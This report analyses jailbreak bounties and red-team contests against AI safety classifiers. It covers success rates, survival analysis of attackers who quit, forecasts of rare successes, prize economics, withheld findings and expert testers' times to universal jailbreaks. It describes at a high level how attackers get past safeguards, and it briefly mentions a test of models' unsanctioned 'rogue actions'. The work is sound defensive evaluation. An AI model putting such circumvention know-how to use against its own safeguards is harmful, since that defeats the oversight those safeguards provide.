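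Data from large contests suggest that participants differ greatly in both skill and effort. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people hid instructions in emails, files and web pages to mislead AI agents that read them. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Contributions roughly followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few people account for much of the total, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also found no clear relationship between the number of people who attacked a model and its failure rate, but most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, too narrow a range to show much about the effect of participant numbers.

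On Crucible, 41.1 percent of users solved no challenges. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5 percent of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked by hand. Automation might have helped the manual users by less than the gap between the two groups. People who can write attack software are probably already more skilled, and the researchers' rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so some of the gap may reflect persistence.

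The share of capable people also depends on the target. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 11 challenges, in which 217 of the 504 people who registered were active. About 98 percent of the active participants solved the introductory task, and about 34 percent solved the last one. The drop was much steeper in Anthropic's open challenge, where 339 people passed the first question and four passed the eighth. An analyst therefore cannot apply a figure such as "1 percent are capable" from one contest to a different classifier, and a bounty with no winners does not provide a figure for its own classifier.

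### Hours and learning

If the discovery rate is constant, 100 hours from one person are as likely to produce a discovery as one hour from each of 100 people. This no longer holds when a task has several steps. Suppose a contest has eight questions that must be solved in sequence, and each takes a participant six hours on average, with the same chance of a solution at every moment. Someone who works for 50 hours has a 59 percent chance of finishing. If five people work ten hours each, the chance that any of them finishes is about 0.2 percent.

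Anthropic's open challenge had this structure, and its four finishes, all in the last two days, fit the pattern. If each finish had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two would be about one in 150. Participants may have worked harder towards the end, especially after Anthropic added prizes on the third day. But even if they did half of their work in the last two days, the chance would be one in 16.

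The 3,700 hours average about 11 per participant, but every finisher needed at least 33. At most about 110 of the 339 participants can have worked that long, so the success rate among those who did was at least 3.6 percent, compared with 1.2 percent among all participants.

How a result with no successes extrapolates to longer campaigns therefore depends on how the success rate changes with time. The table shows this dependence for 183 participants who each work 26 hours, the average in the invited bounty, and find no jailbreaks.

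| Chance of success per hour | Upper bound for a 26-hour campaign | Upper bound for a 100-hour campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with the square root of time worked | 1.6 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Constant | 1.6 percent | 6.1 percent |
| Rises in proportion to time worked | 1.6 percent | 22 percent |

All three rows fit the published result equally well. Real participants did not all work the same number of hours. If a few worked far longer than 26 hours, the 22 percent would be lower, because long campaigns provide most of the evidence when the rate is rising.

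There is also evidence against a rising rate. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant against every model. But they counted every success except exact duplicates, so someone who had found a working method could score again with small changes. The constant rate could therefore reflect a slow search for a first success followed by easy repetition. The models were also much easier to break than Anthropic's guarded systems, with about 3 percent of attempts succeeding. On Crucible, users spent a median of 22 minutes on challenges they solved and 42 on those they did not, which suggests that a long unsuccessful effort is often a sign that success is unlikely.

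The discovery times that Cunningham and colleagues give for their systems can't be compared directly. The 27 and 100 hours for the first two systems are for universal jailbreaks, while the 33 and 30 hours for the later two are for high-risk vulnerabilities, which are easier to find.

A worse problem is that these times come only from people who succeeded. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 hours on average to break a classifier, with the same chance of success in every hour, and anyone who hasn't succeeded after 40 hours gives up. About 4 percent will succeed, taking about 20 hours on average. A reader might conclude that breaking the classifier takes 20 hours, but that figure mainly reflects how soon people quit.

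### Participants who gave up

A participant who stops after 40 hours without finding a jailbreak is a censored observation. The analyst knows only that the person would have needed more than 40 hours to find one. Counting the person as a failure ignores the possibility of later success, and leaving the person out discards 40 hours of evidence. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem when patients leave a trial before it ends.

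The Kaplan-Meier method uses data from both the participants who succeeded and those who stopped without succeeding. At each moment when somebody succeeds, the analyst divides the number of successes at that moment by the number of people still working just before it, and subtracts the result from one. The product of these fractions up to a given time estimates the probability that a participant who keeps working that long has not yet succeeded.

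For example, suppose 100 people join a bounty and 60 quit after ten hours. One of the remaining 40 succeeds at 30 hours. Another 29 quit at 35 hours, and one of the last ten succeeds at 50. Two winners among 100 participants is a success rate of 2 percent. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is

1 − (39/40 × 9/10) ≈ 12 percent,

which is the probability that someone who works for 50 hours succeeds.

This estimate is correct only if the people who quit had the same prospects as those who stayed. In a bounty, the quitters' prospects were probably worse, since people give up when they are making no progress. If so, the 12 percent fits only the persistent minority and overstates what the quitters would have achieved with more time. The estimate is instead too low if people quit because they have found a jailbreak and want to keep it to themselves.

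In a bounty without winners, the estimated curve stays at zero, but the uncertainty around it grows as people drop out. If only ten of the 183 participants in 2024 worked for 100 hours, their failures alone would give an upper bound of 26 percent on the success rate of a 100-hour campaign, compared with 6 percent if the discovery rate is constant. Publishing the number of participants still working after 10, 30 and 100 hours would be more useful to a risk analyst than publishing the total hours.

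*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to jailbreaks, using an automated attacker instead of people. The attacker tried to get AI agents to carry out harmful tasks over several turns of conversation. The study used 176 prompts based on 44 tasks, and the attacker tried up to ten strategies for each. Time is the number of strategies tried, and a task still unbroken after ten is censored. Because every unbroken task has the same cut-off, the Kaplan-Meier curve is the share of tasks broken so far. The method would add more in a bounty, where people quit at different points.

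Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, because the final success rate doesn't show how quickly an attacker succeeded. An attacker that breaks half the tasks on the first strategy and no more after that has an area of 5, while one that breaks the same half only on the tenth has an area of 0.5. They found that later strategies added less than earlier ones. Going from five strategies to ten raised the score for completing harmful tasks from 28.0 to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 67.8 to 72.7 for the open model Qwen3-Next. One likely reason is that attackers break the easy tasks first, which leaves the hard ones. The same sorting would happen in a bounty with participants of mixed skill, where the overall discovery rate can fall even while every participant improves.

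The same framework can estimate how much a factor changes the chance that a strategy succeeds, after adjusting for differences in task difficulty. For Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu were 0.44 to 0.74 times as likely to succeed as attacks in English. A developer could compare experienced participants with beginners in this way, but only if the bounty produced enough successes.

### Forecasting more attempts

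Small tests can badly mislead a developer about what would happen if the same kind of people made many more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* tested models with attacks that had succeeded in its contest. With one query, the models broke the rules for 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours, and with ten queries most models broke them for nearly all.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from failed attempts. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that fails once may succeed one time in 10,000. This chance is the prompt's elicitation probability. Estimating it for each prompt shows that some failed prompts are much more likely to succeed than others.

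They then forecast the largest value among many more prompts. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Based on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations in a sample, they expect a roughly straight line among the highest-scoring prompts when the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is plotted against that score. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

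Suppose the strongest of 100 prompts works one time in a million, and the strongest of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the strongest of 10,000 prompts would work about 0.2 percent of the time, and the strongest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably have recorded no successes.

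Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to predict the strongest of 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Having fewer low forecasts is safer because they give the developer false confidence.

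*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. Estimates from 30 percent of the queries reliably predicted the worst case among the other 70 percent. This is a milder test because the second group is only a little over twice the size of the first.

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who do not adapt. A developer could apply the method to the logs of a bounty with no successes to estimate the risk from another 100,000 similar prompts. The forecast would not cover a participant who used the first 1,000 failed attempts to design a different kind of attack.

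Software testers have a related technique for estimating what they have missed. A fuzzer finds faults in a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through the tested program as a new species and estimates the probability that the next input will discover one. After 100 hours of one run, that probability was about one in 50 million. One estimator it uses, the Good-Turing estimator, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of inputs. If testers keep finding paths they have seen only once, many more probably remain.

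Repeated discoveries in a bounty help estimate the chance that the next prompt will reveal a new method. If the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation system were 13 different methods, each found once, that chance would be about one in 53,000, the same as the overall discovery rate. If 13 people had found the same method, the estimate would be close to zero, and one patch might remove most of the risk. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many of the 13 were distinct. A bounty that pays only for new findings would also make repeats look rarer than they are, because participants have little reason to report them.

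With no successes, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is as unhelpful as the raw success rate. The developer would have to count lesser events instead, such as distinct methods of getting a single target question answered. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate of what remains undiscovered applies only to an attacker who has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. For a bounty, that means an attacker with no more time, skill or computing power than the participants had.

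## Money and rules, and who they attract

A bounty tests a classifier only against the attackers it recruits and reveals only the jailbreaks they report. If nobody claims the prize, the classifier may have been too strong for everyone who tried, the people able to break it may have had better-paid work, or someone may have broken it and kept the method secret. Suppose each of 183 participants has a 1 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and half of those who find one don't report it. The developer will receive no report about 40 percent of the time, and in about three out of five of those cases at least one participant will have a working jailbreak.

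### What the programmes offered

Anthropic's 2024 invitation-only bounty offered up to $15,000 per report. The amount rose with the number of target questions answered, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Sharma and colleagues report a total payout of $95,000, including almost $3,000 paid to participants for answering a survey about the hours they spent.

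The open challenge of February 2025 began without a prize. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different participants won the two prizes, and Anthropic also paid the other two finishers, though it had not promised to, bringing the total to $55,000. Anthropic's standing programme offers more, up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak under the terms of March 2026, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

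OpenAI's rewards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 dropped more steeply below the top prize. It promised $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt cleared every question, and it could decide whether to pay anything for a partial success. In July 2026 it doubled the top prize to $50,000 for GPT-5.6 and for the last weeks of testing on GPT-5.5.

Paying only the first winner discourages people most when the classifier is weak. If 50 participants each have a 5 percent chance of success, a $25,000 prize is worth $1,250 to each if everyone who succeeds is paid, but only about $460 if just the first is. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, the rule makes almost no difference, because more than one winner is unlikely. A participant who suspects that the system is easy to break has a reason to hurry, or to stay away if others have had a head start.

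### What an hour of attacking earned

The 2024 bounty ended without a success, which is compatible with a success rate of at most 1.6 percent per active participant. At that rate, the chance of winning the full $15,000 was worth about $244, or at most about $9.40 an hour over the average of 26 hours. With the average failure probabilities from the uniform, Jeffreys and log-uniform priors, the chance was worth about $3, $1.60 and 40 cents an hour, respectively.

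Anthropic paid out about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 given the uncertainty about hours worked. So for the average participant, payments for partial answers were worth at least twice as much as the chance of the full prize. These payments probably kept people working, but they also rewarded them for getting questions answered one at a time.

Bounties pay unevenly. The open challenge paid about $15 per hour worked, averaged over all participants. According to Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025, the four finishers worked 50 hours on average, so they earned about $275 an hour, while the other 335 counted participants earned nothing. Nobody could have planned on earning $275 an hour, because nearly half of the money was a surprise.

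Professionals compare a bounty with their other work. Network Computing, reporting on a 2013 study of browser bounties, gives the researchers' estimate that a security developer at a browser company costs about $500 a day, or $62.50 an hour over an eight-hour day. The figure is old and includes the employer's overheads, so it is only a rough guide to what a skilled attacker could earn elsewhere. Someone who wants that rate needs a chance of winning of at least

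(hours × hourly rate) / prize.

The table applies this to a campaign of 100 hours, which is how long the person who found the universal jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier reported spending. It doesn't include partial payments or the risk that somebody else wins first.

| Programme | Top prize | Who could win it | Chance of winning needed for 100 hours to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited bounty, 2024 | $15,000 | Any report answering all ten questions | 42 percent |
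| Anthropic, open challenge, 2025 | $20,000 | First universal jailbreak | 31 percent |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | $25,000 | First single prompt to clear every question | 25 percent |
| Anthropic, standing programme, March 2026 | $35,000 | Any new universal jailbreak | 18 percent |
| OpenAI, standing programme, July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak | 12.5 percent |

No average participant had a chance close to these. The prizes make financial sense only to people with good reason to think they are far better than average. Everyone else must have come for the partial payments, practice, reputation or fun. This doesn't necessarily weaken the evidence, because such prizes may select for highly skilled people, but the developer doesn't know how many participants were that skilled.

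If professional time costs $62.50 an hour, a $15,000 prize covers 240 hours of work and a $50,000 prize covers 800. Searching stops paying when a jailbreak takes longer than that to find on average. The 2024 bounty's clean result left an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,580 hours. At that rate, finding one would take about $99,000 of professional time on average, more than six times the $15,000 prize, and at the lower rates that the result also failed to rule out, it would cost even more. As participants realise how hard a classifier is to jailbreak, they stop working for the prize, and the developer has to find other ways of testing the lower rates.

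### An unclaimed prize as a price

Computer scientists have tried to use this reasoning to measure security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) argues that the cost of breaking into a system is an effective metric, and that a developer can measure it from the start of testing until the product is retired. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a scheme in which the producer offers a reward for the first report of a flaw, and the reward grows until somebody claims it. After each claim, the reward returns to its starting value and grows again. If the reward stays unclaimed, the producer can argue that breaking the product costs more than that amount.

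If an attempt takes c dollars' worth of a tester's time and succeeds with probability q, the tester should try when q × R is greater than c, where R is the reward, or equivalently when c/q, the expected cost of one success, is below R. If the reward stays unclaimed for long enough, c/q is probably above R for everyone who knew about the offer, was allowed to accept it and judged their own chances correctly. This lower bound is in dollars, so turning it into a failure probability requires knowing how much attackers are willing to spend.

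Schechter's thesis calls the corresponding quantity the market price of a vulnerability, according to Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006). The post applied the idea to a flaw in how Windows handled one type of image file. Russian hackers had sold an exploit of the flaw for $4,000, and the damage was widespread. The price was low even though the flaw was serious, because a price reflects the cost of finding and selling a flaw as well as the harm it can do.

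Ozment accepts the idea but sees several weaknesses. Testers have to learn the product before they know whether they will find anything, and they aren't paid for that work if they fail. This discourages people from taking part, and Ozment cites auction research showing that one extra bidder can be worth more to the buyer than a better-designed auction. Testers who collude or expect no competition can also withhold a flaw until the reward rises. OpenAI's doubling of its prize in July 2026 would have rewarded anyone who had found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the spring and waited. A developer that raises its prize can look for a cluster of reports in the following days, which would suggest that people had been withholding finds. If none arrive, the earlier lack of reports becomes slightly better evidence that nobody had found a jailbreak.

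Schechter's argument also assumes a criminal who wants money and would rather take a legal reward than risk prison for the same amount. That describes someone who might sell stolen data, but not a group that wants to make a biological weapon and would not accept money instead. Such a group only needs the resources to search for a jailbreak, and five people working full-time for a month would put in 800 hours, the amount of work that a $50,000 prize covers. Even if OpenAI announced that nobody had claimed its prize, that would not show that a jailbreak is beyond the means of a small, determined group.

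Bounties are better suited to comparing products. Schechter suggested that a company could show its product is stronger than a competitor's by offering a high reward for a flaw in its own product that no one claims, while buying a flaw in the competitor's product for less. An AI developer could compare its old and new classifiers this way. If participants quickly claimed $10,000 for breaking the old classifier and the same people did not claim $35,000 for breaking the new one, the new one would almost certainly be harder for them to break.

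### What software bounties show

Software companies have paid for bugs for much longer than AI developers have paid for jailbreaks, and their programmes provide far more successes to study. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments by Google and Mozilla. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties, an average of roughly $1,160, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties, an average of about $3,000. The programmes accounted for 28 percent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's, while company staff and other sources found the rest.

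Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs* attributes the greater popularity of Chrome's programme to its sliding scale, which ran from $500 to $10,000, while Mozilla paid a flat $3,000. The browsers differed in other ways too, so comparing their programmes is weak evidence. If the same pattern holds for jailbreaks, Anthropic's graded payments probably attract more people than a single large prize with discretionary extras. Finifter and colleagues also found that the work rarely paid as well as a full-time job and that most people who received a reward received only one, so the typical participant in such a programme takes part only occasionally.

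Participants also move on to newer programmes. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a launch and then fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the start. By that formula, the tenth week produces about 40 percent as many discoveries as the first, and the fifty-second about 20 percent. A person's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell faster than the rewards rose, so the expected payoff from the tenth find was about a third of the payoff from the first. People who spread their effort over many programmes did better. In the paper's simplest model, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month.

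A quiet month in a standing jailbreak bounty may mean that the best participants have left for a newer target. The developer can check by publishing how much effort participants put in as well as how many jailbreaks they found, because the number of finds falls whether bugs or hunters are becoming scarce. Maillart and colleagues also found that doubling the number of participants went with about 2.1 times as many discoveries. Their explanation is that each person brings a particular set of skills, uses it up and then finds little more. They advise managers to spend money on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping people who have already done well. For a safety classifier, this suggests that 183 new people would provide better evidence than another two months from the same 183.

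The comparison is limited because software programmes pay for a long series of separate bugs, while a jailbreak bounty may have only one or two finds to reward. But a new model or a retrained classifier resembles a new launch, and Maillart and colleagues recommend using major updates to attract attention again.

The best evidence on the effect of higher prizes comes from Google. In July 2024 it raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010 for bugs in its most important systems, after more than ten years with little change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google's own researchers, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after, using 957 bugs from 487 people. Two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed served as a comparison and showed no significant rise in any type of bug.

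Wang and colleagues divided the percentage rise in finds by the percentage rise in average pay to get an elasticity for each type of bug. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good went from 1.5 to 4.7 a month while their average reward rose from about $5,100 to $13,000, an elasticity of 1.34. For bugs of high or critical severity, the elasticity was only 0.24. For bugs in the most important systems it was 7.24, but the 95 percent interval runs from 2.2 to 32. The evidence that the reward caused the rise is strongest for this last group, though Wang and colleagues warn that outside events could have contributed.

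Higher rewards hardly changed the number of new participants each month, but they seem to have attracted a small group of very productive newcomers and led experienced participants to spend more time on the most valuable targets. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who respond to money, from people who come across bugs incidentally and report them if the payment justifies the paperwork. Most participants are in the second group, which is why the number of participants barely changes when rewards rise.

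A bound based on the number of participants doesn't account for their skill. If OpenAI's doubled prize attracts five excellent attackers to a programme with 200 others, the rule of three gives almost the same bound as before, but a result with no successes would be much stronger evidence. A low count can also mislead when rewards are low. Google received few exceptional reports before July 2024, but the monthly rate tripled within half a year, so the low count didn't mean that such bugs were nearly exhausted.

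### Rules that help and rules that hinder

Some bounty rules make success easier than it would be for a real attacker, and others make it harder. Several of Anthropic's rules made it easier. In 2024 the company described the system's architecture to participants and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. In the open challenge, which used an automatic grader, participants could try as often as they liked.

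Feedback matters most to a person who cannot judge the answers. Suppose a jailbreak gives a correct answer half the time and a project needs eight correct answers. With a grader, a participant can repeat each question until the answer passes, which takes about 16 attempts in total. A novice without a grader has to trust the first answer to each question, and all eight will be correct in only one in 256 projects. An expert who can recognise a wrong answer loses much less without a grader.

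The classifiers in the open challenge stayed the same all week. Participants could also fail thousands of times without losing access, which is a large advantage for anyone working by trial and error. In normal service, Anthropic could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers. Members of the standing programme don't pay for their prompts.

These advantages affect the value of a successful report as well as its likelihood. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, argues that a report's value depends partly on the probability that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own staff found and fixed it. Perhaps few real attackers would find a jailbreak that took fifty hours of work with instant grading to develop.

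Other rules make success harder than in real use. When the list of questions is fixed, failing on one can block a win, while a real attacker could look up that step in a textbook and ask the model only for the rest. Deadlines also limit the number of winners. Four people finished the open challenge in its last two days, so another week would probably have produced more. OpenAI accepted applications for its GPT-5.5 programme until 22 June 2026 and ended testing on 27 July, which left the last people admitted about five weeks. Because that programme covered only Codex Desktop, a jailbreak that worked in ChatGPT would not have counted. Five separate prompts would not have won the prize either, though a real attacker could use them. The GPT-5 programme had offered a smaller prize for success with several prompts, but OpenAI dropped it for GPT-5.5.

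Anthropic's terms also forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks, the questions or the safeguards outside the programme, or to identify one another. This makes it harder for them to build on each other's methods, as attackers on public forums do. The application forms probably exclude some skilled people too. OpenAI asks for a name, affiliation and experience, whereas Ozment wanted an independent third party to run the market so that testers could stay anonymous, without fear of retaliation.

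For Anthropic's programmes, the net effect probably favours the participants. A novice who works alone for a few dozen hours against the deployed classifier should do worse than a bounty participant of equal skill, so a bound from the bounty overstates that novice's chances. The bound is less safe for an expert team, which gains little from the grader and can ignore the deadline and the question list. OpenAI's rules favour the classifier, because participants had no published grader feedback to offset the limits of a single prompt, a single product and a short window. A programme with those rules could easily end without a winner even if its model had a jailbreak that a patient attacker would find useful.

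### Finds that never reach the developer

A person who finds a jailbreak can report it, use it, publish it, sell it or do nothing. Ozment argues that a reward eventually leads people to report most flaws to the producer, because anyone who buys or sells a flaw on the black market can also collect the reward for it. The exceptions are flaws that the finder wants to exploit personally and flaws worth more on the black market than the reward. The incentive works best when anyone can claim the reward. It is weaker in an invited bounty, where someone who buys a jailbreak must apply and be accepted before claiming. OpenAI's public safety bounty doesn't create this incentive because it excludes jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*.

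Ozment points out that a tester can also collect the reward and then sell the flaw to buyers who know it will work only until the producer fixes it. A jailbreak can be sold repeatedly, so a hundred buyers at $500 each would match OpenAI's top prize. Ozment suggests holding back part of the reward until the fix is ready, and cancelling that part if attackers use the flaw first. This would be hard to enforce for jailbreaks, because a developer may be unable to tell whether an attacker bought the method or discovered it independently. Anthropic has admitted to fixing reported jailbreaks more slowly than it had hoped, which gives testers more time to sell them.

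Price is only one influence on these choices. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which summarises work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that many factors besides price affect the market for undisclosed software flaws. It recommends rewarding tools and techniques for finding flaws as a more efficient way to use up attackers' stock of undisclosed flaws. Reputation matters too. Anthropic published the names of the open challenge's winners, but members of its standing programme are allowed to reveal little more than that they took part, so people who make their names by publishing jailbreaks give up a good deal by joining.

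In June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a researcher who publishes jailbreaks, said he had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 by using several agents together. Anthropic disputed this and said the examples he posted did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 the same month because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak that he was keeping to himself, apparently because he feared further bans on models. Nobody seems to have verified the claim.

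An analyst should not count this claim as a success, because anyone can make such a claim, while a winning report has to pass a grader. Suppose that 90 percent of people with a universal jailbreak would make the claim, and 30 percent of people without one would. An analyst who had put the chance that the claimant has a jailbreak at 10 percent would then raise it to 25 percent. But the reason for silence is plausible even if this claim is false. If publishing or reporting a jailbreak might lead a government to withdraw a model that the finder likes using, some finders will keep quiet whatever the prize.

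Developers can detect some unreported jailbreaks without participants' cooperation, because the prompts pass through the developers' own servers. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the 2024 prompts to compare versions of the classifier. A developer could grade every answer participants received, including those they never submitted, and publish how many people got passing answers to most of the questions. That number would include participants who broke the classifier and kept quiet, but not anyone who developed the method on another company's model or stopped using the bounty account once the method began to work.

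## What stronger attackers found where bounties found little

A bounty without a winner suggests that people like its participants will rarely break the classifier. Expert testers, and the public after release, have since attacked some of the same or similar systems, so this prediction can be checked against their results. A later jailbreak contradicts a bounty's result only if the attackers faced the same version of the system, met the same standard of success and had the same access. In most published cases, at least one of these differed.

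### Experts against the two-stage classifier

The closest example is the two-stage system in Anthropic's January 2026 paper. Bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in it, but none produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on every question. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

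They do not say who the experts were, how many universal jailbreaks the experts found or how long the work took. They thank FAR.AI and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for attacking various versions of the classifiers, so the experts may have come from one of these organizations.

The experts attacked the same version as the participants, and they probably got it to answer every question, which no participant had done. The footnote qualifies a claim about answering every question, and that would be odd if the experts had done no better than the participants. But they may have met only the looser standard near the start of the paper, where Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. By that definition, all five of the bounty's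 high-risk vulnerabilities would count as universal, since each covered at least six of the eight questions, and the bounty would have missed nothing.

The participants reached the model through an API, the interface that lets software send prompts, so they too could have automated their attacks. Cunningham and colleagues also do not say whether the experts had more access than this, such as to the classifier's scores.

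The bounty's upper confidence bound holds up better than the conclusion that the system had no universal jailbreak, which was wrong. Zero successes in 569,000 prompts is compatible with up to one per 190,000, and experts with automated tools could have sent several times 190,000 prompts. If participants worked at the pace of the later test on the production system, about 114 prompts an hour, they put in roughly 5,000 hours, which gives a bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,670 hours. Experts who needed 100 hours per jailbreak would have been at least 17 times as productive as the average participant. That is plausible, given how unevenly skill is spread in large contests, so the bound was probably true of the participants but did not show what the experts could do.

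The five high-risk vulnerabilities that participants found in the two-stage system gave better warning than their lack of full successes. In the last-generation system, four of 13 high-risk vulnerabilities were full successes. At that rate, five would be expected to include one or two full successes, with about a 16 percent chance of none. The five near misses were therefore a reason to expect that a stronger attacker would succeed fully.

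No one has published an expert result of this kind for the production system that followed. In the web post accompanying the paper, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for it, but did not mention that experts had found some for its predecessor. The production system faced only about a third as many bounty prompts as its predecessor, although its participants failed even at half detail. It also has a different first stage, so the experts' methods may not carry over. Still, its bounty result is no better than the kind of result that had already failed to predict what experts could do.

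### How long the UK's testers needed

The UK AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of several developers, so its results come closest to a common measure of them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the institute's testers could still break every leading model. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributes these gains to engineering investment, because a model's general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance.

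Because these testers always succeed, only their hours can indicate which system is stronger.

The institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including those in which the model acts as an agent over several steps. OpenAI had supplied the requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a figure for the final version.

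The results for GPT-5.6 are worse for the developer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute tested the system over several rounds, and OpenAI improved it after each. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some of them worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public benchmarks. Some of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers were less worrying because the jailbreak badly weakened the model.

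If "several" means three rounds, success in all three gives a 95 percent lower bound of 37 percent on the chance that such a team succeeds in a round. The true figure is probably much higher, but the rounds were not independent, because the testers used what they had learned in earlier rounds. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch. The institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

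These testers had far better access than a criminal would. OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its policy, the written reasoning of the model that makes the final blocking decision, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would therefore need more hours than they did, though how many more is unknown. Four private testing organisations had similar help for more than a month from 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found, but not how much they found.

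OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks gave less alarming results. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0 percent, and after OpenAI added further protections it solved none. The last result covers only that one attack, so publishing it alone would have given readers a much better impression of the safeguards than the institute's findings support.

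None of this tests OpenAI's biology bounties, since the institute's universal jailbreaks were for cybersecurity, where OpenAI's defences appear to be weaker. OpenAI reports that, on sets of deliberately difficult cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the biology examples and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones, although the two sets may not have been equally hard.

The institute published another report on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026. According to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026), the testers were looking at unsanctioned behaviour by the models themselves and had switched off the filters against cyber misuse, so the report is no evidence about how hard the classifiers are to break.

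The times of seven hours in late 2025, six for GPT-5.5 and "hours" for GPT-5.6 don't establish that progress has stopped, because the subjects and the access differed and the testers improved with practice. Measuring the classifiers' progress would require a team whose skill stayed the same from one model to the next, which is probably impossible.

### Fable 5 before release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that hand cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), two contests on a platform run by the company Gray Swan tested these safeguards before the release. In the public contest, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind the same classifier and a similar activation check. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal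 jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were among the simpler and more ambiguous ones in the set. In the private contest, vetted participants attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded.

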